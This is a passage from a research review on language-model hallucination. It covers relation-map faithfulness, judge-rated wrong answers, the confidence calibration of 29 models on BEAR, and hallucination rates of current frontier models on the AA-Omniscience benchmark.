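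The two measures generally agree, though. When Lu and colleagues calculated faithfulness for their own kind of map, it averaged 53–56% over 28 relations, compared with 20% for always predicting the most common first token. Faithfulness correlated with $\Delta\cos$ at 0.86 to 0.90, and with invented answers on SyntHal at 0.53 to 0.83. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the cosine measure, even if that measure scores constellations too high.

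### Wrong answers about real subjects

The same four models also answered questions about the real people, companies and stars in the 47-relation set. For 15 factual relations, they gave 13,960 answers that differed from the listed one. A judge with web search rated 80.9% of these as the right kind of thing, such as a real country when the question asked for a country. This share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.82.

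For example, one model named Nike as the maker of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. Nike is the wrong company, but it does make products. For the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, the answer was "Salomon Menuhin", which the judge rejected because no publicly known person has that name.

The scoring rule probably creates part of this correlation, because an answer counts as the right kind only if it names something that exists. Almost any country a model can name exists, while a made-up full name seldom belongs to a known person, so relations with parents as answers are bound to do worse. A second judge checked only whether the model's answer was publicly documented, without seeing the listed answer. This check gave correlations of 0.73 to 0.76, but it has the same bias. Some answers marked wrong may also be outdated or correct alternatives to the listed answer.

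### Confidence in the chosen answer

Even when a model always answers, the probabilities it gives its answers could show which ones are doubtful. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik tested whether they do for 29 models of up to 12 billion parameters, using BEAR, which ranks complete statements by probability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

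The researchers calculated the model's confidence by applying softmax to the scores of the possible statements. In BEAR's example about the capital of Uganda, this gives 65% for Kampala, 26% for Bandar Seri Begawan, 7% for Thimphu and 2% for Buenos Aires. The model's confidence in Kampala is 65%, or 38% if measured by its lead over the second-placed city. Another method averages the confidence over five wordings of the statement, counting a wording as zero if it produces a different answer.

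To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers by confidence into 20 equal groups. They then calculated

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{g=1}^{20} |\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g|,$$

the average gap between the two. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, top answer's probability | Gap, lead over second answer | Gap, average over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
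| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 7.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2% | 8.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.0% | 11.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| OPT-6.7b | 42.8% | 15.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| BERT-large | 19.3% | 45.2 | 30.2 | 19.8 |

Most models were overconfident, and BERT-style models were much more so than others with similar accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because BERT's score for a statement isn't a true probability. Averaging over wordings usually worked best, but when the wordings produced different answers, the researchers made the unusual choice of taking the one in which the model was least confident. The small gaps in the last column therefore may not apply to a model's best guess.

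Kissling and colleagues report how calibration changes with the number of answer options, but they don't report it for individual relations. Using BEAR's one-to-one relations, they offered models anywhere from a few options to all 60. As the number rose, both confidence and accuracy fell, but in the smallest GPT-style models confidence fell faster, so the gap between them narrowed. In larger models the gap stopped changing after 15 to 20 options. With five options, GPT-2 large chose correctly 49% of the time, and its calibration gap was 33 points.

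A model could appear more overconfident on a relation with five possible answers than on one with 60 simply because of the test format.

Researchers can also use a model's confidence to decide when it should refuse to answer. Discarding Gemma-7B's least confident answers, less than 30% of the total, raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 points. Applying the same cut-off to each relation separately would show where low confidence is a useful sign of a wrong answer. BEAR has no unanswerable questions, but researchers could put SyntHal's invented subjects into its templates and check whether confidence drops.

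### How often current models guess

The evidence by relation comes from small open models, but there are overall figures for the strongest current ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. It began with 6,000 specialist questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is

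$$\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones and $a$ the number of refusals. The rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, not how many of all its answers are wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones. Results on the new version for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 models appear in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The overall score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which makes it possible to work out the figures marked with an asterisk:

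| Model | Correct | Incorrect, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12%* | about 57%* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65%* | 17%* | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 5%* | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2%* | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. In November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

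Models that know more don't always guess less. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

Some leading models have much higher rates here than the small models had on SyntHal with the "I don't know" instruction, even though both prompts invite refusals. The questions probably explain much of the difference. A model may easily identify Dalete Systems as unfamiliar, while a specialist question about a real court case can seem familiar enough to attempt.

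Artificial Analysis breaks the overall scores down by field and, for software, by programming language, but not by relation. Many of the questions don't reduce to a simple triple, such as which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. It is therefore unknown whether the strongest models also make up an answer more often when asked for a constellation than when asked for a chief executive. SyntHal's 3,000 questions are public, so researchers could test this by running them on current models with several prompts.
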